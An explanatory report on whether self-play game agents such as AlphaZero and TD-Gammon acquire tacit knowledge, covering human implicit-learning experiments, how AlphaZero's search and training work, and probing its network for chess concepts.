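# Whether self-play training produces knowledge that learned agents use but cannot state

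## What tacit knowledge and self-play are

AlphaZero, presented in 2017 by Google's AI company DeepMind, is a computer program that plays chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi. It plays chess better than any human. It started with only the rules, without opening theory, master games or advice about which pieces to protect, and improved by playing against itself. Like a grandmaster, it may give up a rook for an attack, but it cannot explain the decision, whereas a grandmaster can usually give some explanation, right or wrong.

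People have skills they cannot explain, and philosophers call the knowledge behind such skills tacit. As a working definition, tacit knowledge is knowledge that guides an agent's actions but that the agent cannot report. An agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a person or a program. AlphaZero cannot report anything because it has no means of producing words. It is harder to settle whether it has knowledge that guides its moves, and whether its inability to report is anything like that of a cyclist who cannot explain how to balance.

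### Learning by self-play

AlphaZero's skill lies largely in a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula. The network takes a list of numbers describing the chess position and multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The last layer gives the output. The numbers computed inside the network for a given input are called activations. The weights are fixed once training ends, but the activations change with every position. Whatever the network has learned is in the weights, but a researcher who wants to know whether it represents a threat to the king in a particular position will usually look at the activations.

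AlphaZero's network has two outputs. One is a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, given as a probability for each possible action. The other is a value estimate, a prediction of how the game will end from the given position. If the opponent leaves a queen undefended, a good policy puts most of its probability on the capture, and the value estimate is already close to a win. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero runs a tree search, trying out possible continuations instead of simply playing the move with the highest probability. The search uses the policy to find promising lines and the value estimate to evaluate the positions they lead to.

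At the start of training, the weights are random, so the moves are roughly random too. Reinforcement learning improves them. The agent acts and receives a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that tend to bring reward more likely. In chess, the reward can be a single number given at the end of the game for a win, draw or loss. That number contains no information about which move decided the game or why.

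In self-play, an agent trains with or against its current self or earlier versions of itself. Programmers do not need to find opponents of the right strength, because the opponents improve as the agent does, and each game provides experience from both sides of the board. The earlier versions are checkpoints, which are copies of the agent saved during training. Researchers can also use checkpoints to compare the agent with its state a day or a week earlier.

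Researchers often measure an agent's playing strength in Elo, the rating scale that chess players use. Only differences in rating matter. If one player leads another by D points, the leader's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a draw worth half a point. A 75-point lead gives an expected score of about 61%, and a 200-point lead about 76%. An agent in self-play can gain hundreds of points over its earlier checkpoints without its training involving any text about chess.

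### Knowing more than one can tell

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Faces are the usual example. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd at once, but hardly anyone can describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to do the same. An essay in Communications of the ACM treats this as the main obstacle for early AI in perception. Programmers could not write down rules for recognising faces because they had no conscious theory of how they did it themselves, and programs succeeded only when they could learn from examples.

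Chess is different because people have written down advice about it for centuries. AlphaZero's makers gave the program none of it. Some of what the program learned may therefore be knowledge that humans can already put into words, even though the program can't.

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had drawn a related distinction in the 1940s between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is the case. Someone may know that a cyclist stays upright by steering into the fall, for example, and still not know how to ride. But knowing how to do something isn't always tacit knowledge. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out in 1968 that Ryle's distinction covers a family of cases. *Tacit Knowledge*, a background paper from the London School of Economics, recounts that these include people who can do something and can also explain it correctly, where the two abilities are independent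 of each other. A physicist who cycles to work may be one of them.

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi wrote that a skilled performer follows rules "which are not known as such to the person following them", and called such rules unspecifiable. LSE's paper identifies two readings of that word. On the weak reading, the rules work without anyone specifying them, and attending to them may even do harm, as when a person thinks too hard about catching a ball. On the strong reading, nobody could specify the rules even in principle. Polanyi seems to have intended both. A patient enough observer could write down the ball-catcher's rules on the weak reading but not on the strong one.

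### Three reasons for not stating what one knows

Polanyi's ambiguity is one of several. An agent may fail to state what it knows for three different reasons, and each has its own name in this report.

*No output for words* means that the agent has no way to produce language. Babies recognise faces and voices well before they can talk, and AlphaZero's builders designed it to output only moves and value estimates. Lacking a way to produce language doesn't show whether an agent's knowledge could be put into words. A network that cannot speak might still rely on a principle as ordinary as putting rooks on open files.

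*No access* means that the agent can speak, but its speech does not draw on what guides its action. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, borrow an example from the psychologist George Miller. People can give their mother's maiden name at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they can only answer that it just came to them. A language model, a program trained to produce text, would be in the same position if one part of its computation picked a strong chess move and another part composed a textbook-style reason when a user asked for one. That reason might be true of the position without describing what produced the move. A faithful explanation gives the factors that produced the action.

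*Not expressible* is the strongest of the three. It means that neither the agent nor any outside expert could put the knowledge into usable words. A wine taster's palate and a pianist's touch are possible human examples, though Polanyi himself supposed that such connoisseurship survives in science and technology just where nobody has yet replaced it with a measurement. A possible machine example would be a judgement of chess positions that depends on thousands of small interacting quantities, so that any rule short enough for a player to remember fails too often to be useful.

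Fodor argued that nothing belongs in this last category. He held that an organism can know how to do something only if there is an answer to the question of how one does it. If a machine can reproduce the behaviour, its program is such an answer, and the program can be translated into English sentences. LSE's paper objects that similar outputs need not have similar causes: a quartz watch and a mechanical one both tell the time, but taking one apart teaches little about the other. That objection doesn't apply to a neural network, because the network is itself the machine being explained, and its complete description, including the weights, is stored in a file. But reading out millions of weights would not help anyone play chess, which is why the definition asks for *usable* words. How short and general a description must be to count as usable is a matter of degree, and much of the argument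 about machines depends on it.

Most disputes on the subject confuse three reasons an agent may be unable to state what it knows: it has no output for words, it has no access to the knowledge, or the knowledge cannot be expressed in words. It is a mistake to treat AlphaZero's inability to explain its moves as evidence of insight beyond human language, because AlphaZero has no output for words. The opposite mistake is to conclude from a chatbot's fluent explanation that none of its knowledge is tacit, since it may lack access to some of what it knows. If an agent has no output for words, outsiders can examine its network or attach a system that produces them. If it lacks access, they have to check its explanations against what actually drives its behaviour. Neither method works if the knowledge cannot be expressed in words.

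### Testing for unreportable skill in people

Experiments on healthy adults provide evidence about whether people can access what they know and, to some extent, whether that knowledge can be put into words. They don't address the ability to produce speech, because healthy adults can talk. These experiments usually compare what people do with what they can say about it.

Nisbett and Wilson reviewed several decades of such comparisons and added small studies of their own. In one, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

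The review also describes an older experiment, from 1931, in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling. The cords were too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other. When people were stuck, Maier casually brushed past one cord and set it moving. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it as a pendulum. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third said that the hint had helped them. Some participants had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

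Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly explain their own behaviour by applying a common-sense theory of what would plausibly cause it, rather than by looking inward. Their explanations are right when the theory happens to be right. In one supporting study, people read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* with or without a description of a messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Those who had read the version without it predicted almost the same effect. The first group therefore showed no privileged access, the ability to report on oneself better than an outsider with the same evidence could.

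The evidence has weak points, some of which Nisbett and Wilson listed themselves. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. People may also have been right that some other factor mattered more. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also asked their questions seconds or minutes after the event, so the studies cannot show that people are never accurate. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the article's legacy mixed because it was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet no experimental programme was continuing it.

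Choosing stockings isn't much of a skill. For learned skill the standard experiment is the sugar factory of Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*. Participants managed a simulated factory and tried to hold its output at a target level by deciding, turn after turn, how many workers to employ. They did not know the rule that governed the output. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give it as

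P(t) = 2 × W(t) − P(t−1),

where W is the number of workers in hundreds and P the sugar output in thousands of tons, both kept between 1 and 12. On about two thirds of turns the program also moved the result up or down by one unit at random. The catch is the last term, because the same decision has different results depending on the output before it. With output at 5,000 tons, employing 800 workers gives 11,000 tons. Employing 800 again brings it back to 5,000. To stay at a target of 9,000 tons a manager needs 900 workers, but only once output is already there.

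Practice made Berry and Broadbent's participants significantly better at controlling the system but had no effect on their ability to answer written questions about it. Verbal instruction improved the answers but did not improve control unless participants also talked aloud while they worked. Dienes and Berry (1997) report in *Implicit learning* that many of those asked to write down their method protested that they were "unable to put it into words", and others said only that they had raised and lowered the work force to change the sugar level.

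A later study by Stanley and colleagues, which Dienes and Berry also describe, measured the gap between what learners could do and what they could explain by testing whether their instructions helped novices. The learners wrote instructions every ten turns, but these improved the novices' performance only if the learners had written them about forty turns after their own performance had improved. This delay is what we would expect if the learners had limited access to their knowledge, and it is hard to reconcile with knowledge that nobody could express.

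### Whether the experimenter asked the right question

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, accepted that people often perform better than they can explain, but denied that this shows unconscious learning. They set two conditions that a test of awareness must meet before a failure on it counts as evidence of unconscious learning.

Under the Information Criterion, a test of awareness must ask for the information that is responsible for the performance. Some experiments in the 1950s failed to do this. Experimenters asked people to say whatever words came to mind and murmured approval after every plural noun. The speakers produced more and more plural nouns but could not state the rule, which looked like learning without awareness. In 1961 Don Dulany showed that they had been following a rule of their own, that approval came for staying with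 the same kind of thing. A person who hears approval after saying "emeralds" goes on to "rubies", which is also a plural noun. The speakers knew what rule they were following, but the experimenters had asked about a different one.

The Sensitivity Criterion requires a test to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. Open questions do this poorly because people recognise many items that they fail to recall unprompted. A participant filling in a questionnaire also no longer has the screen, the keys and the rhythm of the task as reminders.

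Shanks and St. John thought that experiments like the sugar factory might fail on both counts. A manager could do well by learning separate facts, such as that 700 workers is the right number when output is 5,000 tons. That manager would do poorly on questions about the general rule, but might readily state the facts if asked. Buchner and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They reasoned that good managers spend most of their time near the target and so see less of how the factory behaves elsewhere, which is what many of the questions are about. Among 38 students, those who had met a wider range of situations in the second half of the task did worse at control (a correlation of −0.40) and better on the questions (0.37). Practice raised the average only from 7.6 to about 9.1 successful turns out of 30, which was not a statistically significant gain.

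Their explanation is incomplete, though. In a second experiment, they gave one group a new target in every block so that its members would see more of the factory. This group did see more of it, but answered fewer questions correctly than the group with a constant target, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, reviewed the sugar factory research and found little evidence for a strong separation between skill and reportable knowledge.

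Dienes and Berry answered Shanks and St. John by proposing to ask whether people know that they have the knowledge, rather than whether any test can draw it out. Their best evidence comes from artificial grammars, in which participants memorise strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings fit. In one experiment participants classified 63% of strings correctly, against 50% for guessing, while a simulation that used only the rules they could state reached 53%. Questions about particular letters recover much of the knowledge that people leave out when asked to describe the rules in general, which supports Shanks and St. John. But participants also scored well above chance on strings where they believed they were guessing, and by that measure about a third of the responses in one study rested on knowledge that people did not know they had. Dienes and Berry still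 judged that convincing evidence was lacking.

The human experiments show that people can regularly do more than they describe without prompting, and they provide fair evidence that people can be unaware of knowledge they are using. They give very little support to the idea that such knowledge cannot be put into words at all, because researchers kept finding more of it when they asked better questions.

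Researchers can inspect a trained network more directly than a human participant. They can record every activation, change some of them and run the same position again, so they need not rely on questionnaires. The Information Criterion still applies, since a network may have learned something other than what the researcher is looking for. The question of whether self-play produces tacit knowledge divides into smaller ones. Does the network store the knowledge? If so, does it use that knowledge when it chooses a move? Can people or other programs extract the knowledge, and can they put it into words? Can an agent that uses language report the knowledge itself?

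## How playing earlier versions of itself trains an agent

AlphaZero's network learned only from a procedure that the program repeated over millions of games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists what was built in beforehand: the rules, an input and output format shaped like the board, a limit on the length of games, and the typical number of legal moves, which sets how much randomness goes into play.

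### One cycle of AlphaZero

In each cycle, the network generates candidate moves, a tree search tests them, the program plays the game to the end, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to fit the results of the search and the game.

The network receives the current position and the seven before it as a stack of 8 × 8 grids. Most grids represent one type of piece, with a 1 on each square that holds such a piece. The policy gives a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero.

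The tree search then runs 800 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position that the search has not evaluated yet. At every position s on the way, it takes the move a with the highest score:

score = Q(s,a) + k × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value estimate of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. P(s,a) is the policy's probability for the move. N(s,a) is the number of times earlier simulations tried it, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and the constant k sets how much the search explores. Q favours moves that have led to positions with high value estimates. The rest of the formula favours moves that have a high probability under the policy but that the search has rarely tried. The formula comes from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver,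 Schrittwieser and colleagues, which introduced AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor.

In an invented position with three legal moves, the policy gives a pawn capture a probability of 0.6, castling 0.3 and a knight retreat 0.1. After ten simulations, the search has tried them 6, 3 and 1 times, with average values of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.30. With k = 1, the capture scores 0.37, castling 0.59 and the retreat 0.46, so the next simulation tries castling. If the averages stay the same, after 100 simulations the search will have tried the capture roughly 20 times, castling 70 and the retreat 10, even though the policy gave the capture the highest probability.

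Each simulation stops when it reaches a new position, rather than continuing to checkmate. The network estimates the position's value, and the search adds this estimate to the average for every move on the path. After the last simulation, AlphaZero picks its move at random in proportion to the visits, so here it would castle about 70% of the time. It also mixes some noise into the policy's probabilities before each search. Without this randomness, it would keep playing much the same game. AlphaZero then uses the same network to search for the other side's move, and repeats the process each turn until the game ends.

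### What the training algorithm rewards

For every position in a finished game, the program stores the position, each move's share of the visits and the final result. The training algorithm draws batches of 4,096 stored positions and changes the weights a little to reduce a number called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The result z is 1 if the player to move went on to win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's value estimate for the position. Their squared difference is large when the prediction was badly wrong. In the middle term, π(a) is move a's share of the visits, p(a) is the policy's probability for it, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up over all moves. With its minus sign, this term is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the policy matches the search. In the last term, θ stands for all the weights and ‖θ‖² for the sum of their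 squares. Multiplying this sum by the small constant c (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero) gives a slight penalty for large weights, which discourages the network from fitting the quirks of particular games.

In the invented position, the visit shares are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so the cross-entropy is

−(0.2 ln 0.6 + 0.7 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.102 + 0.843 + 0.230 ≈ 1.18.

The sum would reach its minimum, about 0.80, if the policy matched the search exactly. The minimum is above zero because the search divided its visits among several moves. To reduce the sum, the training algorithm moves probability from the capture to castling. It leaves the knight retreat's probability about where it was, because that already matches the search. One update closes only a small part of the gap between the policy and the search, because the same weights also determine the policy in every other position.

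The value estimate changes in the same way. If it was 0.2 and the player to move went on to lose, the squared error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and the algorithm lowers the estimate. It lowers the estimate even if castling was excellent and the player blundered thirty moves later, because it trains the estimate for every position toward the final result of the game. The estimates therefore distinguish good positions from bad ones only after many games. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training.

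A better network improves the next searches, which then give the network better targets. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. Once fully trained, it played Stockfish 100 times without losing. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it depended much more on judging which positions were worth examining.

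AlphaGo Zero's trained network was a strong Go player on its own, but its superhuman play came from combining the network with search. Silver and colleagues tested this by letting the network play its most probable move without any search. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the earlier program that had beaten the European Go champion. With search, the same network reached 5,185.

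The training targets don't include the reasons a move is good or bad. Suppose the search visits a pawn capture less often because it opens a file for the opponent's rook, which gives mate four moves later. The search tree contains that line of play, which is the closest thing to a reason that the procedure produces. But the stored targets are only each move's share of the search visits and the result of the game. The network learns to give the capture a lower probability without ever being trained to predict the mating line.

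The network may still learn to detect dangerous open files, since this would help it predict the visit shares in other positions. But the loss doesn't depend on whether the network can report the danger. Two networks with identical outputs would have the same loss, apart from the small term for the weights, even if people could easily read the danger from only one network's activations.

### Why an agent needs its former selves

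AlphaZero trains only against its current self. Many other agents also play against old checkpoints, because an agent that learns only to beat its latest version can cycle through the same strategies. This can happen in rock-paper-scissors, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses as its example of a game with no single dominant strategy. If an agent always throws rock, the best answer is paper, so the next version always throws paper. The third version always throws scissors, and the fourth is back to rock, even though each version beats the previous one in every game.

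Fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown described in 1951, avoids this. Each new version plays the best response to the average of all earlier versions. Suppose the agent starts with rock again and repeats its last throw when two throws are equally good. The first ten versions consist of 1 rock, 3 papers and 6 scissors. After 100 versions the totals are 28, 36 and 36, and after 1,000 they are 325, 351 and 324. The agent still repeats the same throw in longer and longer runs, but the history grows faster than the runs do, so each run changes the average less. The shares approach one third each, and no opponent can gain an advantage against that mixture.

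Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, explain that the averages in fictitious play converge in this way in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. They converge to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. But the latest version may not converge. The 1,000th version in the example throws scissors every time, and anyone who knows this can beat it with rock. Heinrich and Silver therefore gave their agent two networks. The first learned the best answer to the other players' past behaviour, and the second learned to imitate the agent's own past answers, which made it a model of their average.

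In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game played with a six-card deck, this agent came close to an equilibrium, while common reinforcement learning methods failed to converge. When Heinrich and Silver limited the agent's memory to its recent behaviour, it also failed to converge.

Larger systems keep the idea of varied past opponents but seldom follow the theory exactly.

| Program | Game | Opponents in training | Human games |
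|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | The best checkpoint so far, playing both sides | None |
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi, Go | The latest network, playing both sides | None |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | The latest version in 80% of games, past versions in 20% | None |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | For its main agents: 35% current agents, 50% all past players, 15% mainly past players that they could no longer beat | 971,000 |

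AlphaGo Zero saved a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps and tested it in 400 games against the best player so far. The checkpoint replaced that player only if it won more than 55% of the games. AlphaZero dropped this test. Neither program was designed to play a range of old opponents, yet "Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" reports no cycling or sudden forgetting during AlphaGo Zero's training. It probably helps that both players see the whole board in chess and Go, so a good player doesn't need to be unpredictable the way a poker player does. AlphaGo Zero also learned from its most recent 500,000 games, which included games by several earlier versions.

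OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the team video game Dota 2, played past versions of itself during training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that this was meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to play against a wide variety of opponents because a few tricks are enough to beat its last version. The training system gave each past version a score and lowered that score whenever the current agent won, so the agent more often faced the versions it still struggled to beat.

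*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar using a league of agents. For much of their training, the main agents played past opponents chosen with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's chance of beating the opponent and p is a positive constant. With p = 2, an opponent the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. Other agents, called exploiters, trained mainly to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. In a simplified version of the system, agents trained by plain self-play reached a high Elo rating but did worse against their own past versions.

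### Programs that learned from human games

AlphaStar began by imitating human players, which alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then took it past 99.8%, while penalizing it for moving too far from the imitation. Vinyals and colleagues say they needed human games because an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, and random experiments are very unlikely to produce the thousands of well-chosen actions that make aircraft worthwhile. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also began with thousands of human games, according to DeepMind (2017).

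An agent that starts by learning from human games may have copied habits that people can already explain. OpenAI Five did not learn from human games, but its developers designed intermediate rewards by hand and wrote fixed rules for some parts of play. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are therefore the clearest cases of skill that didn't come from people.

To compare self-play with learning from human games, DeepMind trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict human experts' moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play network did, but within 24 hours of training the self-play program was beating it. This suggests that AlphaGo Zero wasn't just getting better at playing like a human.

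Agents trained by self-play have rediscovered a good deal of what people know about Go and chess. AlphaGo Zero found standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to prefer variations that were new to professionals. It learned late in training to handle ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. AlphaZero independently found the twelve most popular human chess openings. So self-play produces at least some knowledge that people already have words for, and researchers have since looked for such concepts inside the network.

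### Skill against unfamiliar opponents

Playing only one opponent can produce a narrow skill. Orsula (2024), in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents to control a simulated robot arm. One played only against a fixed baseline program supplied by the organisers of a robotics competition. The other played against a pool of up to 25 frozen opponents, which started with the baseline and gradually filled with earlier versions of the agent. Over 20 matches against the baseline, the agent trained only against it won by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1, while the self-play agent won by 6.1 to 0.2. But when the two agents played each other, the self-play agent won by 14.3 to 0.7.

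The agent without self-play had learned to beat one program, and most of that skill was useless against another. The result is less informative about the self-play agent, because Orsula compared only one agent of each kind and the winner faced an opponent with very narrow experience. Orsula's full method also added opponents trained to play aggressively or defensively, so variety may matter more than whether the opponents are copies of the agent.

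The air-hockey agent kept improving during most of its training, but its average reward hardly rose because its opponents were improving too. A steady win rate in self-play can mean rapid progress or none, so researchers have to test an agent against fixed opponents to find out which.

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues tested whether a skill learned through self-play would also work outside the contest. They trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" to wrestle in a ring. A wrestler got 1,000 points for knocking its opponent down or pushing it out and lost 1,000 for a defeat or a draw. Early in training, it also got points for standing up and staying near the centre. The humanoids developed a stable stance and learned to headbutt. In one run, a wrestler at the edge of the ring tried to step aside as its opponent charged.

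The researchers then removed the opponent and hit a humanoid wrestler with simulated wind, which it had never encountered. In the weakest wind, it lasted an average of 372 out of a possible 500 steps before falling or leaving the ring, compared with 179 for a humanoid that had learned only to walk. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a summary for a general audience, says the walkers would "fall over immediately", which overstates the difference. The comparison also favoured the wrestler because it had trained to hold its ground against shoves. Still, the wrestler had learned something about balance that worked without an opponent.

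The choice of opponents affected how well the wrestlers learned. Bansal and colleagues trained agents in four ways and had them fight each other. Humanoids won 25% of their matches if they had trained only against the latest version, 35% if they had trained against versions from the whole of training, and 63% if they had trained against versions from the most recent half. Ants did best, at 50%, when they had trained against versions from the whole of training. The researchers suspect that the results differ because an untrained humanoid falls over by itself, so its opponent learns nothing, whereas an untrained ant is still hard to push out of a small ring.

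Training against past versions only partly solved the problem of narrow skill. After very long training, the agents did well against familiar kinds of opponent but poorly against agents from a separate training run that started from different random weights. Training three agents together, each against the others and their past versions, made the humanoids stronger but hardly changed how well the ants played. An agent's past versions cover only some of the ways to play a game, and even superhuman Go programs have lost to strategies that self-play had not prepared them for.

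### What backgammon players learned from TD-Gammon

People began learning from self-play programs long before AlphaZero. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that taught itself backgammon. It estimated each side's chances of winning from a given position. After every turn, the training algorithm adjusted the previous estimate towards the new one, or towards the actual result if the game had ended. *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* reports that the network reached a strong intermediate level when given only the raw position, and came extremely close to the best human players when its input also included hand-crafted features, such as the strength of a blockade.

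Backgammon experts changed how they played because of TD-Gammon. With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, the usual advice was to slot, which means moving a single checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. The opponent might hit the exposed checker, but if not, the player could build an aggressive position. TD-Gammon gave a higher rating to splitting the two checkers furthest back, a more cautious move that takes one of them from the 24 point to the 23. Tournament players tried the split and did well with it. Within a few years slotting had disappeared from tournaments, although it came back for the 2-1 roll in 2006. Kit Woolsey, a backgammon expert, considered the program better than any human at weighing risk against safety.

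TD-Gammon gave these players only moves and estimated chances. They had to work out for themselves why the cautious move was better, and could do so in terms they already used, such as risk and safety. People could therefore put at least some of what the program had learned into words, even though the program itself could not. But people had also supplied some of the concepts in its input, so its judgements may have been easier to explain than those of a program that started with only the rules.

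## What can be read from the trained network

Backgammon players had only TD-Gammon's moves and estimates to learn from, but anyone who has a network's weights can also examine its activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a concept from those activations. If the probe succeeds on positions outside its training data, the activations contain information about the concept.

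### Fitting a probe

A researcher testing whether AlphaZero's network represents mobility needs thousands of positions, each with a mobility score. Mobility is roughly how many squares one side's pieces can reach compared with the other's. Conventional chess engines can supply the scores because their programmers wrote formulas for calculating them. Stockfish 8, for instance, evaluates a position by combining separate scores for material (the pieces each side has), mobility, king safety, threats and other features.

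The researcher then runs every position through the network, leaving its weights unchanged, and records the activations at one layer. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, did this for a network with 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations. Their probe multiplies each activation z by a weight w of its own and adds up the results:

prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

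Fitting the probe means choosing the weights and the constant b to make the following quantity as small as possible:

average of (concept score − prediction)² + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₆₃₈₄|)

The average measures the probe's error. The rest is a penalty on large weights, and the constant λ sets its strength. The penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe is sparse, using only a small share of the activations. Without the penalty, a probe with more than 16,000 weights could fit coincidences in its 100,000 training positions. The fitted weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a concept vector. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether the player to move is in check, a further function turns the sum into a probability.

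The last step is to test the probe on new positions, of which McGrath and colleagues used 30,000. For numerical concepts, they measured success by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − m)²

where c is the concept score, g the probe's prediction and m the average concept score. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that always predicts the average gets 0. Say four positions have mobility scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the probe predicts 1.5, 2, 3.5 and 5. The squared errors add up to 1.5. The squared distances from the average, which is 3, add up to 14. So r² is 1 − 1.5/14, or about 0.89. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0. An accuracy of 90% then counts as 0.8.

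The probe is simple because the raw board already contains everything about the position, so a powerful enough probe could work out the concept by itself. A layer of the network can put this information into a form that a weighted sum can pick out, though it can't add any. In an earlier and longer version of their paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with an encrypted image, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder to understand.

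### Controls

Researchers also fit the probe to the network's input, because a high score doesn't show that the network has learned anything if the probe does just as well on the raw board. For example, a probe can read the number of pieces a side has from the input and from every layer at every stage of training, so a high score on piece count isn't evidence of learning.

Another control is the same network before training. Its weights are random, but it still turns the board into thousands of numbers, some of which may correlate with the concept by chance. If a probe does much better on the trained network, the improvement must come from what the network learned.

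Researchers also replace the concept with random labels to check whether the probe could fit anything at all. In the AlphaZero study, the score for random labels was zero everywhere. This was almost certain, because no probe can predict fresh random numbers for unseen positions, so the control mainly guards against mistakes in the procedure. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a harder test for language models. Each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same in the test, so a probe can succeed by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real concept minus its accuracy on the arbitrary labels. A probe that gets 90% on the concept and 85% on arbitrary labels provides little evidence about the network.

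### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero again for a million steps and used positions from human games to fit probes at every layer of many checkpoints. They looked for the parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation and for 116 concepts they had programmed themselves, such as pins, forks and isolated pawns.

| Concept | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score for the position | r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 training steps onward |
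| The opponent threatens mate in one move | High accuracy, rising throughout the network |
| A queen capture is possible | High accuracy, rising over the early layers |
| Stockfish's score for threats | Relatively low, with a peak in an early layer and then a fall |
| Stockfish's score for material | Falls in the later layers after 100,000 steps |
| Number of own pawns on squares of the own bishop's colour | Low even at its best |

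For many concepts, the probes did badly on the raw board and on the untrained network, and usually didn't improve until about 32,000 training steps. In networks trained for longer, accuracy rose steeply through about the first ten layers and then stayed level. The later layers mostly compute things that are not on the researchers' list of concepts. A second training run gave very similar results.

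Chess players already have words for these concepts, so the claim that AlphaZero's knowledge is not expressible is false for this part of it.

The probes' failures are harder to interpret. The concepts they predicted poorly mostly concerned pawns, and for a few of these accuracy stayed near zero. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the probe is at fault, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a pawn concept may depend on more activations than a sparse probe can use. The probes also scored low on threats overall, but they predicted particular threats, such as mate in one, quite well. AlphaZero may therefore detect the same threats as Stockfish but weight them differently. Shanks and St. John raised the same problem about human participants, who may know something other than what the experimenter asks about.

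Such a disagreement appears in the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for this because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for the coming capture. The probe was therefore detecting useful information that the Stockfish score leaves out.

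### When the concepts appear

The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from a few human concepts, and tracked how each concept's weight changed during training. Material mattered first, while king safety, threats and mobility counted for little until about 32,000 steps. When the only inputs were the differences in the number of each type of piece, the weights after 128,000 steps were close to the values that beginners learn (3 pawns for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen).

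AlphaZero's opening play developed quickly in the same period. For the first 25,000 steps, its policy gave all opening moves roughly equal probability. It then began to favour advancing the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares, the two most common first moves in human chess. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability it gave to four standard replies to the king's pawn move rose from 20% to 80%. Refining these openings took hundreds of thousands of further steps.

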